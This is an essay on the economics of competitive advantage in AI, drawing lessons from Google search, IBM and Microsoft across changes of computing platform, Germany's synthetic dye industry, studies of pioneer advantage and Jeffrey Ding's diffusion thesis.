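Habit probably carries over from search to AI assistants. People who are satisfied with one assistant have little reason to test another, and they may underestimate the ones they haven't tried. This currently helps ChatGPT at least as much as Google. ChatGPT gained its audience mainly through its own website and app, while Google held the search defaults on nearly every phone. Those defaults protected Google from other search engines but didn't stop people from trying a different kind of product. Defaults may matter more once assistants are similar enough that few people bother to compare them, though programmers and businesses already compare them carefully.

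The value of user data is less certain. Google built its early language models LaMDA and PaLM without data from search users. Its older ranking systems learn from up to a trillion examples of user behaviour, while some newer ones need only a billion. But an assistant that looks things up still has to find the right pages, and witnesses at the trial said that click data remained very useful for finding them. Google's user data may therefore help Gemini more with choosing sources than with reasoning about them.

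Assistants also cost more to run than search engines, which makes defaults harder to pay for. Google's search business had gross margins of 76% to 82% between 2014 and 2021. In late 2025, OpenAI kept about a third of its revenue after the cost of running its models. If it had also paid 33.75% of its revenue for default placement, the share Google once paid Apple, nothing would have been left. A default could even make its finances worse by bringing in people who use the assistant often but never pay. Cheaper answers or more advertising could change that, but for now Google can pay for an assistant's default placement from its search profits.

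## IBM and Microsoft: strong in one kind of computer, weak in the next

Microsoft spent nearly $100 billion on Bing without catching Google in search, and during that time its own lead in personal computers (PCs) was just as hard to break. IBM had earlier held a similar lead in mainframes, the large computers that run a company's accounts, orders and payroll. Both companies had money, skilled people and loyal customers when the next kind of computer arrived. IBM led in PCs for a few years and then lost control of them, and Microsoft never led in phones.

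### The System/360 gamble

In the early 1960s IBM sold five lines of computers, and programs written for one generally didn't run on another. A customer that outgrew its machine had to rewrite its software anyway, so it might as well consider a competitor. On 7 April 1964 IBM announced a single family, System/360, to replace all five. By IBM's account, its six models covered a fiftyfold range of performance and could all run the same software.

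IBM's System/360 cost about $5 billion to develop, twice the company's 1962 revenue, according to the Computer History Museum. The original plan had allowed $675 million, according to AIwire (2014). The managers of all the existing computer lines opposed the project, but IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., went ahead. By autumn 1966 IBM had sold 4,000 of the machines. The System/360 family eventually brought in more than $100 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 7th*.

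Several strengths then reinforced one another. Compatibility let customers buy a faster processor or a new disk drive and keep their programs. Most customers rented their machines, so a manufacturer took years to recover the cost of each one, and IBM could bear that wait more easily than smaller rivals. IBM's salespeople knew what each customer planned to do next, and they had a strong say in which of IBM's competing research projects became products. Good service made IBM a safe choice for cautious managers. IBM was often not the first with a new technology, but it was very good at turning other people's inventions into products its customers trusted.

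### Where the challengers came from

Although General Electric was a larger company than IBM, it sold its computer business in 1970. The electronics company RCA left the market a year later. Through the 1960s and into the 1970s, IBM kept between two thirds and three quarters of the American market for general-purpose computers. That was two to three times the sales of all its rivals combined, but the ratio didn't keep growing. Economists who testified for IBM in an antitrust case compared its sales with those of the whole data-processing industry and found a much smaller share that was falling. Both measurements can be right, because much of the industry's growth was in products outside IBM's main market.

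*Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) explains this pattern by looking at competition between platforms rather than firms. A platform is a set of compatible components on which companies and users build applications. Buyers write programs and train staff for it, while suppliers develop products that work with it. Each side's investment makes the other's more valuable, and either side loses much of what it has spent if it leaves.

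Suppose a company rents IBM equipment for $1 million a year and has spent $4 million on programs that run only on it. A rival's equally good machines cost 30% less, so switching would save $300,000 a year. At that rate, the company would need more than 13 years to recover the $4 million cost of rewriting its programs. A laboratory with no IBM programs to rewrite would save 30% from the first day.

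Challengers therefore do best when they start with customers like the laboratory. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, mainly to engineers. Minicomputers attracted their own programs and suppliers, and DEC later used them to compete for IBM's business customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry.

IBM recognized the threat from DEC and responded with the 4300, a smaller computer of its own. The mainframe division insisted that the 4300 keep some of IBM's existing technology, but the designers gave up full compatibility to make technical improvements. IBM priced it below its mainframes but above DEC's machines. Most buyers rejected the compromise.

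### IBM builds a personal computer

PCs also began outside IBM's market, among hobbyists and people who played games. By the end of the 1970s office workers were buying them to run VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, and IBM became interested. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) reconstruct what happened next from press accounts and the recollections of Bill Lowe, who proposed IBM's PC project.

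IBM gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to design a PC and let it break many of the company's rules. The group bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called. It published technical details so that other companies could make software and accessories, and it sold the machine through shops such as Sears. Managers elsewhere in IBM could object only if they went to headquarters immediately to explain themselves, and for a year none did.

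When the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, the official forecast was about 200,000 sales, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. IBM's reputation had reassured corporate buyers and persuaded programmers that the machine would succeed. Its lead in mainframes therefore helped it at the start of the next platform.

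Success also caused conflict inside IBM. The PCjr, a cheaper model for homes, had a widely ridiculed keyboard and sold poorly. A small start-up might have been content with the PCjr's sales, but managers in IBM's mainframe business thought such failures damaged the company's reputation for reliability. IBM's sales staff also resented losing commissions when their customers bought PCs from shops. In January 1985 IBM gave another division control over retail sales of PCs, ending what remained of the group's independence.

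After that, new PCs needed approval from across the company, and they were reliable but late and expensive. Compaq, one of several makers of IBM-compatible "clones", beat IBM to the first PC with Intel's 80386 chip. IBM then launched the PS/2, whose proprietary design would help PCs exchange data with mainframes. Few PC buyers needed that yet. In 1988 the clone makers agreed on a rival design that worked with customers' existing expansion cards, and IBM lost its control over the standard. When it sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005, it had about 5% of the world market.

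IBM never lost its lead in mainframes, but the lead became less valuable as smaller computers took over more of the work. The company lost about $8 billion in 1993. It later recovered, largely by selling services.

### Why the old business got in the way

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson argue that IBM suffered from diseconomies of scope, the opposite of the economies of scope that favour large AI developers:

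cost of both together > cost of old business alone + cost of new business alone

A company can often avoid these extra costs by keeping the two businesses apart, as IBM tried to do. But some assets are "necessarily shared" because they belong to the whole company. Reputation is the main example. A mainframe customer whose PC broke down could lose confidence in IBM, no matter how independent the Florida group was.

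Suppose a company's reputation can fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (slow and dependable) to 10 (fast and experimental). Its old business earns $100 million a year at 0 and $5 million less for each point above that. Its new business earns $40 million a year at 10 and $4 million less for each point below that.

| Company's reputation | Old business | New business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
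| 5 | $75 million | $20 million | $95 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $40 million | $90 million |

The company earns most by sacrificing the new business, while a start-up with no old business can choose 10 and earn $40 million. If the new market doubles, the company would earn $130 million at 10 and should choose 10 too. But by then, customers and programmers may have invested in the start-up's platform.

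This problem differs from the more familiar fear that a new product will take sales from an old one. PCs weren't yet replacing mainframes in 1985, when IBM ended the division's independence. The theory also explains why a company might neglect a new market even when its managers understand it and its engineers can build the product.

### Windows and the defeat of Netscape

Microsoft gained the control over PCs that IBM had lost. People bought PCs that ran Microsoft Windows because most programs were written for it, and programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it. PC makers competed to sell machines that ran those programs, which brought prices down and attracted more users. Microsoft didn't have to build the computers, and it had contracts with both the PC makers and the programmers.

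In 1994 the start-up Netscape released a web browser that ran on Windows, Apple's Macintosh and other systems. Programmers could write applications that ran inside the browser, so users might eventually stop caring which operating system they had. Microsoft's managers had considered making a browser that April but decided against it, partly because they doubted that anyone could make much money from the open internet. The company's founder, Bill Gates, changed his mind in spring 1995, after employees who had been working on the idea without permission arranged for him to spend an evening on the web.

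The first version of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, was much worse than Netscape's. Microsoft set up a separate internet division, which grew to about 4,500 people, and nearly caught up in quality by late 1997. But a nearly equal product wouldn't have been enough to win back the market. Microsoft also required PC makers to include Internet Explorer on every new computer and threatened to retaliate if they included Netscape.

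Rapid growth made this strategy powerful. Suppose 10 million people use browsers, all of them Netscape's, and the number of users doubles every year. If every new user keeps the Internet Explorer that came with the computer, Microsoft has half the market after one year and three quarters after two, without persuading any Netscape users to switch.

Netscape could still reach people through the companies that sold internet access. Microsoft paid many of these companies to distribute only Internet Explorer, but the largest, AOL, wanted a place on the Windows desktop instead of money. Microsoft agreed, even though it had promised to favour its own online service, MSN, which competed with AOL. Many of MSN's staff left over the next year.

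The internet division also came into conflict with the Windows division, which wanted the browser to work only on the newest version of Windows so that people would upgrade. The internet division needed it to run on every computer that could run Netscape. Once Microsoft was winning, it put the Windows division in charge of the browser, and many of the employees who most wanted to build internet businesses left. Microsoft had protected Windows, but other companies came to lead in search, online shopping and social networks.

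Microsoft could defeat Netscape because most people still reached the internet through a Windows PC. It did not have this distribution advantage on devices that didn't run Windows.

### Phones and the cloud

Microsoft was making software for phones years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Phone Scoop, a website about mobile phones, expected Microsoft to benefit from its existing corporate customers and its huge community of Windows developers, who could use familiar tools to write for phones. But the developers' skills were easier to transfer than their programs, which were designed for a large screen, a keyboard and a mouse and had to be rewritten. People could also choose another company's phone without giving up their PC.

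Bresnahan and Greenstein, in *Mobile Computing*, describe a trade-off between coordination and exploration that also makes it hard for leaders to move from one kind of computer to the next. A company that controls a platform is good at getting many suppliers to work towards the same design. But when nobody knows what customers will want next, the industry needs many companies to try different designs, and a leader's commitments to its developers and customers restrict how much it can experiment.

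Their main example is Research in Motion, whose BlackBerry phones led the business market. It had the money and technical ability to make consumer phones, and it offered new models and an app store. But its developers and its reputation were tied to business customers, so it struggled to attract the programmers it now needed.

Google succeeded with a very different approach. It bought Android rather than developing a phone system from scratch, and it let manufacturers change the software and sell apps outside Google's own store. Google too was already a leader, in search, but its old and new businesses helped each other, and it had much less of the conflict that hurt IBM's PC business. Android phones used Google search by default, so more phones meant more searches and more advertising revenue.

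Speed also mattered, because Apple's users and developers were already attracting one another. Microsoft's redesigned system, Windows Phone, didn't arrive until 2010. In August 2011, Xconomy's *And Then There Were Three* described Microsoft as an underdog that depended on other companies, chiefly Nokia and HTC, to make its phones. Windows Phone peaked at under 4% of worldwide smartphone sales in 2013. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the following year.

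Microsoft did much better in cloud computing, although Amazon had started earlier. Its cloud service, Azure, opened in 2010 and had more than $75 billion in revenue in the year to June 2025. Azure also enabled Microsoft to supply OpenAI with computing power. Cloud customers were often companies that already bought Microsoft's software and valued its reputation with large businesses. Microsoft also let them run Linux, a free competitor to Windows, rather than restrict Azure to protect Windows. This fits the theory of shared assets, but so would many other outcomes. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson wrote in 2012 that Microsoft's future on the internet was unclear, and they gave no way to measure in advance how severe a conflict between an old business and a new one would be.

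### Antitrust, mistakes and luck

Government action is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, describes an active policy by Congress and the Justice Department against IBM. The department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982. The lawsuit may have made IBM more cautious. Also in 1969, IBM began to price software separately from hardware, which helped independent software companies. But IBM gained its lead in PCs around the time the case ended and lost it several years later, so the lawsuit can't easily explain the loss.

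The Justice Department and 20 states filed their main lawsuit against Microsoft in May 1998, after the company had decided to put the Windows division in charge of the browser. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it overturned an order to split the company in two. Fear of another lawsuit may have discouraged Microsoft from using Windows against Google and other young internet companies. Antitrust therefore explains some of Microsoft's missed opportunities on the internet better than it explains IBM's decline. Antitrust matters less to what happened to Microsoft in phones, because Apple and Google reached their users without Windows.

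Management mistakes are harder to separate from diseconomies of scope. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson insist that both companies were excellently managed. Dosi (2012), in *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, accepts their history but compares their interpretation to that of Dr Pangloss, who believes in Voltaire's *Candide* that everything happens for the best. He puts more weight on habits, shared beliefs and internal politics, and thinks IBM could probably have kept both businesses as loosely connected parts of a holding company.

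One of IBM's decisions supports Dosi's argument. When IBM launched the PS/2, it stopped selling the PC/AT, its best-selling PC, in the United States. IBM's European business kept selling the PC/AT, which continued to sell well. IBM's need to protect its reputation can explain why it preferred a proprietary design, but not why it withdrew a popular product.

Luck affected the timing and the choice of winner. IBM first wanted CP/M, the most popular PC operating system, but CP/M's owner feared that IBM would learn its secrets. IBM then turned to Microsoft, which bought a clone of CP/M to supply it. In 1985 the mainframe business was booming, which strengthened its managers in their dispute with the PC division. They might have had less influence in 1978, when the economy was different. Luck explains why Microsoft rather than another software company gained from IBM's mistakes, but not why IBM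 couldn't recover from them despite its huge early lead.

These explanations are compatible, and two companies are too few to weigh them precisely. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson also chose cases in which a leader struggled. IBM had earlier moved successfully from punched-card machines to electronic computers. The researchers attribute that success to the fact that the two businesses didn't conflict, since both could use the same reputation and sales force. A change of technology alone therefore isn't enough to displace a leader.

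### Leading within a platform and across a change

A leader is hard to displace while customers, developers and suppliers keep investing in its platform. When a new platform begins, some of the leader's advantages carry over better than others.

| Advantage | IBM: from mainframes to PCs | Microsoft: from PCs to phones |
|---|---|---|
| Money and engineers | Transferred | Transferred |
| Customers' existing programs | Did not run on PCs | Needed rewriting for phones |
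| Reputation | Helped at first, then caused conflict | Helped more with businesses than with consumers |
| Distribution | Sales force competed with shops | PC contracts gave no control over Apple's or Google's phones |

Money and engineers gave both companies a chance to compete in the next kind of computer, and IBM used them well at first. But the feedback loops that had protected their leads depended on existing programs, customers and distribution. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that leads persist within a platform, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a company can lead the next one. It also gives only limited support to the claim that advantages compound, since IBM's share of its main market stayed high but didn't keep growing.

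### What would count as a change of platform in AI

A change of platform in AI would have to make a large part of the leaders' investment hard to reuse. A much better model wouldn't be enough, even if it came from a new company. If it ran on the same chips, reached customers through the same kinds of apps and cloud services, and could take over those customers' existing work, most of what the leaders had built would still be useful. The change would probably also begin with customers the leaders served poorly, and only later attract their main customers.

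One example would be a way of training models that worked as well on many cheap, scattered computers as in a giant data centre, which would hurt the owners of data centres and the developers with long leases. Another would be a kind of model that ran best on chips that couldn't use Nvidia's CUDA software, which would hurt Nvidia. People might also start using AI mainly through a new device whose maker chose the assistant, which would hurt companies that depend on today's apps.

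The rise of coding agents meets only part of this test. ChatGPT's audience did little to help OpenAI in that market, but OpenAI could use the same models, chips and research methods for coding as for chatbots, so it could compete without starting again. Chatbots were a larger change for Google, because its search defaults didn't protect it from them, but its chips and profits were still useful.

The timing of any such change matters because compute contracts are long. The IBM PC appeared 17 years after System/360, and the iPhone 26 years after the IBM PC. Anthropic's compute commitments run for 19 years, to 2045.

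## Synthetic dyes: how Germany overtook Britain and kept the lead

Germany's dye makers stayed ahead for more than 40 years as one family of dyes replaced another, whereas IBM lost control of the personal computer while it still led in mainframes. The Germans did this even though Britain had invented synthetic dyes, mined more of the raw material and had far more customers. They lost much of their lead only when the First World War cut them off from foreign buyers.

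### Britain's head start

Until the 1850s dyers coloured cloth mainly with plant extracts. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student at the Royal College of Chemistry in London, accidentally produced a purple dye while trying to make the malaria medicine quinine. He opened a factory with his father and brother the next year. The colour became fashionable after Empress Eugénie of France began wearing it, and a British patent protected the family from competitors.

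Britain seemed certain to dominate the synthetic dye industry. The dyes came from coal tar, a waste product of making gas for street lamps, and Britain mined about six times as much coal as Germany in 1859. It had 23 times Germany's cotton-spinning capacity in 1852, and London was the world's main financial centre. Perkin's professor, August Wilhelm Hofmann, predicted that Britain would soon produce more dye than any other country, as Murmann (2002) recounts in *The coevolution of industries and national institutions*.

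British and French companies led for only about eight years. According to Murmann's *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, Germany had about half of the world market by 1870 and about 85% by 1900, and it kept that share until the First World War. Its sales were roughly equal to everyone else's combined in 1870 and nearly six times as large by 1900. Estimates of its share just before the war range from 75% to 90%, or three to nine times everyone else's sales. Even the lowest estimate implies that Germany's lead compounded for some decades, though it seems to have stopped growing around 1900.

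| Country | Cotton-spinning capacity in 1913 (Britain = 100) | Share of the world dye market in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20 | about 85% |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | 6.2% |
| Britain | 100 | 3.1% |
| United States | just over 50 | 1.9% |
| France | 14 | 1.2% |

A large home market didn't decide the outcome. Domestic coal didn't either, since Germany imported most of its coal tar from Britain and Switzerland had no coal.

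### A surplus of chemists

Germany and Switzerland both had a supply of organic chemists, who study carbon compounds such as dyes. After Napoleon's conquests, many rulers of the 39 German states spent more on medical training, hoping for healthier soldiers. Medical students had to learn chemistry, so universities hired more chemistry professors. One of them, Justus von Liebig, had his students do original research, and they became skilled at making new compounds.

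Germany eventually had about 30 university departments of organic chemistry, while France had two main centres. When the most influential French teacher of industrial organic chemistry died in 1867, nobody took over his teaching laboratory, and France trained hardly any new dye chemists for years.

German universities trained more chemists than the country could employ, and some of those chemists started companies. Murmann counts 116 German companies that entered the dye industry before 1914, compared with 47 in Britain and 35 in the United States. Between 71% and 78% of entrants failed in each country. German companies were therefore no more likely to survive than British ones, but more of them entered, so 25 survived, compared with 11 in Britain.

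Other German chemists went to work in Britain, and for a while they made up for Britain's own lack of training. But Hofmann returned to Germany in 1865, and many others found good jobs there as the industry grew. British companies then had to pay more than German ones to hire the same people.

This became a feedback loop, as successful German dye companies hired more chemists and used their money and influence to get universities to train still more. Henry Böttinger, a director of the dye maker Bayer, sat in the Prussian parliament and worked closely with Friedrich Althoff, the official who handled Prussia's professorial appointments. The dye companies also helped pay for a national chemistry institute. The same feedback hurt Britain, where a shrinking industry had less influence and hired few graduates, so universities had little reason to expand their teaching of organic chemistry. Of 502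 chemists surveyed in the British chemical industry in 1902, only 59 had graduated from an institution of higher education.

At the end of the 19th century, Prussia alone spent £476,000 a year on universities, 18 times as much as the British government. By 1911–12 Prussia was spending less than six times as much. Britain was catching up in funding, but it still had only 3% of the dye market when the First World War began.

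### Laboratories, factories and salesmen

German companies began by copying British and French dyes and finding cheaper ways to make them. Germany had no effective patent protection until 1877, which made copying easy. In France, a court gave one company a patent so broad that it could shut down its rivals. At least seven French companies moved production to Switzerland, which had no patent law.

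By the mid-1870s German companies were inventing dyes of their own. After 1877 the larger ones set up research laboratories, among the first in any industry. They then used patents to stop others from copying dyes, as they had once done themselves. ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) describes their "carpet patenting" and their lobbying in 1891 against Swiss copying.

The laboratories mattered because no dye stayed valuable for long. Perkin's purple sold for only a few years, and by 1914 customers could choose from about 900 synthetic dyes. But each new family of dyes required much the same chemistry, so German skills carried over from one family to the next, unlike the programs of IBM's mainframe customers.

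Large factories also made many dyes from the same intermediates, the compounds produced partway between coal tar and the finished dye. Suppose the equipment for one intermediate costs 1 million marks a year, and the equipment for each dye made from it costs another 100,000. A company that makes only one dye spends 1.1 million marks a year on it. A company that makes ten dyes from the same intermediate spends 2 million, or 200,000 per dye.

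Textile mills also had to learn how to apply each dye, because one that holds well on silk may wash out of cotton. German companies employed technically trained salesmen and demonstrators to teach them. Bayer (2020) lists its dyers, colourists and "application technologists" among the company's milestones for 1887. A British rival therefore had to match the service as well as the price.

### Chandler's three investments

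In *Scale and Scope* (1990), the business historian Alfred Chandler compared the 200 largest companies in each of the United States, Britain and Germany. He argued that lasting leaders invested in three things, as Applied Abstractions' *Chandler* (2010) summarises: plants large enough to gain economies of scale and scope, national and international sales networks, and managers to supervise and coordinate the whole. On this view, the advantage goes to the first company to make all three investments rather than to the inventor. Bayer is one of Chandler's main examples.

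Today's claim about full AI stacks is similar in that each investment is worth more when combined with the others. A huge dye plant loses money if nobody sells its output, and so does a huge data centre. But Chandler counts management as a separate investment, whereas descriptions of the AI stack usually run from chips to users and leave management out. His version fits some of the AI cases better. Google had chips and users in 2022 but had not organised itself to launch a chatbot, and Meta's models improved sharply after it reorganised its laboratory.

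Chandler's account gives less support to the idea that a leader must own every layer. The German companies bought their coal tar from Britain, the country they were beating, much as OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies that compete with them.

The sociologists Neil Fligstein and William Roy criticise Chandler for leaving out politics. Murmann agrees, arguing that Bayer's size gave it an advantage only because the company also helped to shape patent law and the universities. Comparing companies within Germany gives Chandler more support. Jäger started in the same town as Bayer, five years earlier, and also came from the natural dye trade. Bayer built laboratories, a professional management and a worldwide sales force, while Jäger remained a small family business with less than 1% of the German market in 1914. Chandler's account explains why Bayer beat Jäger better than it explains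 why the three largest dye makers, Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, were all German.

Chandler's argument is also weak because he studied the largest companies, which leaves out any that made the same three investments, in factories, salespeople and managers, and went bankrupt. It also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a company that is already winning can afford more factories and managers. Later industries didn't always follow his pattern either. In personal computers, Intel and Microsoft each controlled one layer and did better than IBM, which had far more of all three.

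### How the war ended the lead

Germany exported about 80% of its synthetic dyes in 1913, and they were its largest export. When war began in August 1914, the British blockade cut off most of that trade, and textile mills in Britain and the United States ran short of dyes. Dye factories could also make explosives, so governments began to treat the industry as a matter of national security.

In 1915 the British government helped finance a new company, British Dyes. After the United States entered the war in 1917, it seized German-owned property, including Bayer's American factory, which it auctioned the following year. It also sold thousands of German chemical patents to the Chemical Foundation, a new organisation that licensed them to American companies. The patents left out much of the practical knowledge, and the American company DuPont later recruited chemists from Bayer. DuPont and others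 helped build up American university research in organic chemistry, which the country had lacked.

Protection continued in peacetime. From 1921 Britain banned unlicensed dye imports, and the United States imposed high tariffs. By 1924 Germany's share of world dye exports was barely 40%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with its earlier share of the whole market, but the fall was clearly large. Germany was still the biggest exporter, so the war had reduced its lead but not ended it.

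Open trade had strengthened the German lead because it gave other countries little reason to make their own dyes. A British mill could buy a better product from Germany than from a British company, and each purchase from Germany weakened the British industry. Once trade stopped, their dependence on German dyes gave governments a reason to fund rivals that could not have survived in an open market. A commercial lead can look strongest just before a political break, because no other country has kept the capacity to compete.

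The American lead in AI also depends on trade, since American companies sell abroad and rely on Taiwan to make their chips. But replacing the German dye makers took a world war, confiscation and years of protection, in countries that already had large chemical industries. Most countries that buy American AI couldn't do the same. They would also be trying to catch up with a technology that changes much faster than dyes did.

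### How often pioneers keep their markets

The histories of dyes, search engines and personal computers are famous partly because companies won or lost dramatically, so they may mislead us about how long leads usually last. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) looked for more systematic evidence on companies that were first to sell a new kind of product.

Earlier studies had found that such pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average. Many of those studies used surveys of surviving companies, which leave out pioneers that failed. Successful companies also tend to remember themselves as first. In one database, 52% of businesses said they were among their market's pioneers.

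Golder and Tellis instead studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using books and articles written as close as possible to the events. They could calculate detailed results for 36 categories. They compared the pioneer in each with the "early leader", the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling the brand in that category | 47% | 8% |
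| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but the gap was only five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. Counting only the pioneers that survived raises their average market share from 10% to 19%, so leaving out failed pioneers explains about half of the difference from earlier studies.

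The choice of categories probably didn't make pioneers look worse than they are. Golder and Tellis deliberately included 12 categories from a list of long-lasting leaders and seven with famous pioneers. Even among those seven, only two pioneers still led.

The comparison with early leaders is less fair, because an early leader has by definition already won a large share of the market, while a pioneer has only entered it. The 13-year gap doesn't show that waiting is a good plan, because the table leaves out the companies that waited and failed. Golder and Tellis cite Chandler to support their view that early leaders succeeded by committing large resources, but they didn't measure those resources.

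A failure rate of 47% is also hard to interpret without the failure rate of later entrants. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared pioneers with later entrants in markets for industrial goods. The 184 pioneers in markets for improved versions of existing products were more likely to survive than the 298 early followers, but the 55 pioneers in markets for really new products were no more likely to survive than the 101 followers.

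*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* finds that pioneers earn higher profits for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that, because their costs are higher. That is long enough to make pioneering worthwhile for some investors, but an AI developer whose model is out of date within months may earn higher profits for far less time.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often where later entrants benefit from newer technology. *First in, First out* (2004) finds that network effects help pioneers of radical or technologically intensive products survive longer. AI improves quickly and has weak network effects, so both findings suggest that being first offers little protection.

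Established leaders do better than pioneers. Golder, Irwin and Mitra followed the leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. According to ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership*, half of the leaders lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product, and they almost never regained it. OpenAI, by contrast, lost and regained the top model score several times in under three years. The top place in a model ranking is evidently much easier to lose and regain than an established lead in sales.

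### Ding on leading an industry and using a technology

Germany's success in dyes made a few companies rich, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this contrast in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) to argue that dominating one new industry matters less to a country's power than spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, faster than its rivals do.

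Ding's main evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. Germany led in advanced chemistry, but American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and applied basic chemical processes widely. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy. Ding attributes such differences to how many ordinary engineers a country trains to adapt a technology, rather than how many star scientists it has. In a 2025 ECIPE podcast, he stresses that he is explaining how technology contributed to these changes, not everything that makes a country powerful.

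*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits take decades to appear, far longer than politicians plan ahead. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want a way to recognise good training institutions before a technology has spread. Otherwise, anyone applying the theory risks judging the institutions good because the technology spread. They also ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers, which could make a broad base of engineers less important.

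David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was much smaller. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%. Kang's objection still has some force, and it also applies to Germany. Both countries had smaller economies than the United States, so their cases can't fully separate the effect of spreading technology from the effect of size.

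Ding expects the United States to have an advantage over China in AI because it has more people who can put AI to use across the economy. His argument implies a different goal from that of the American export programme, which aims for market share. A country could sell most of the world's AI chips and gain less than one whose factories, hospitals and offices use AI better, even if the second relied on open-weight models.
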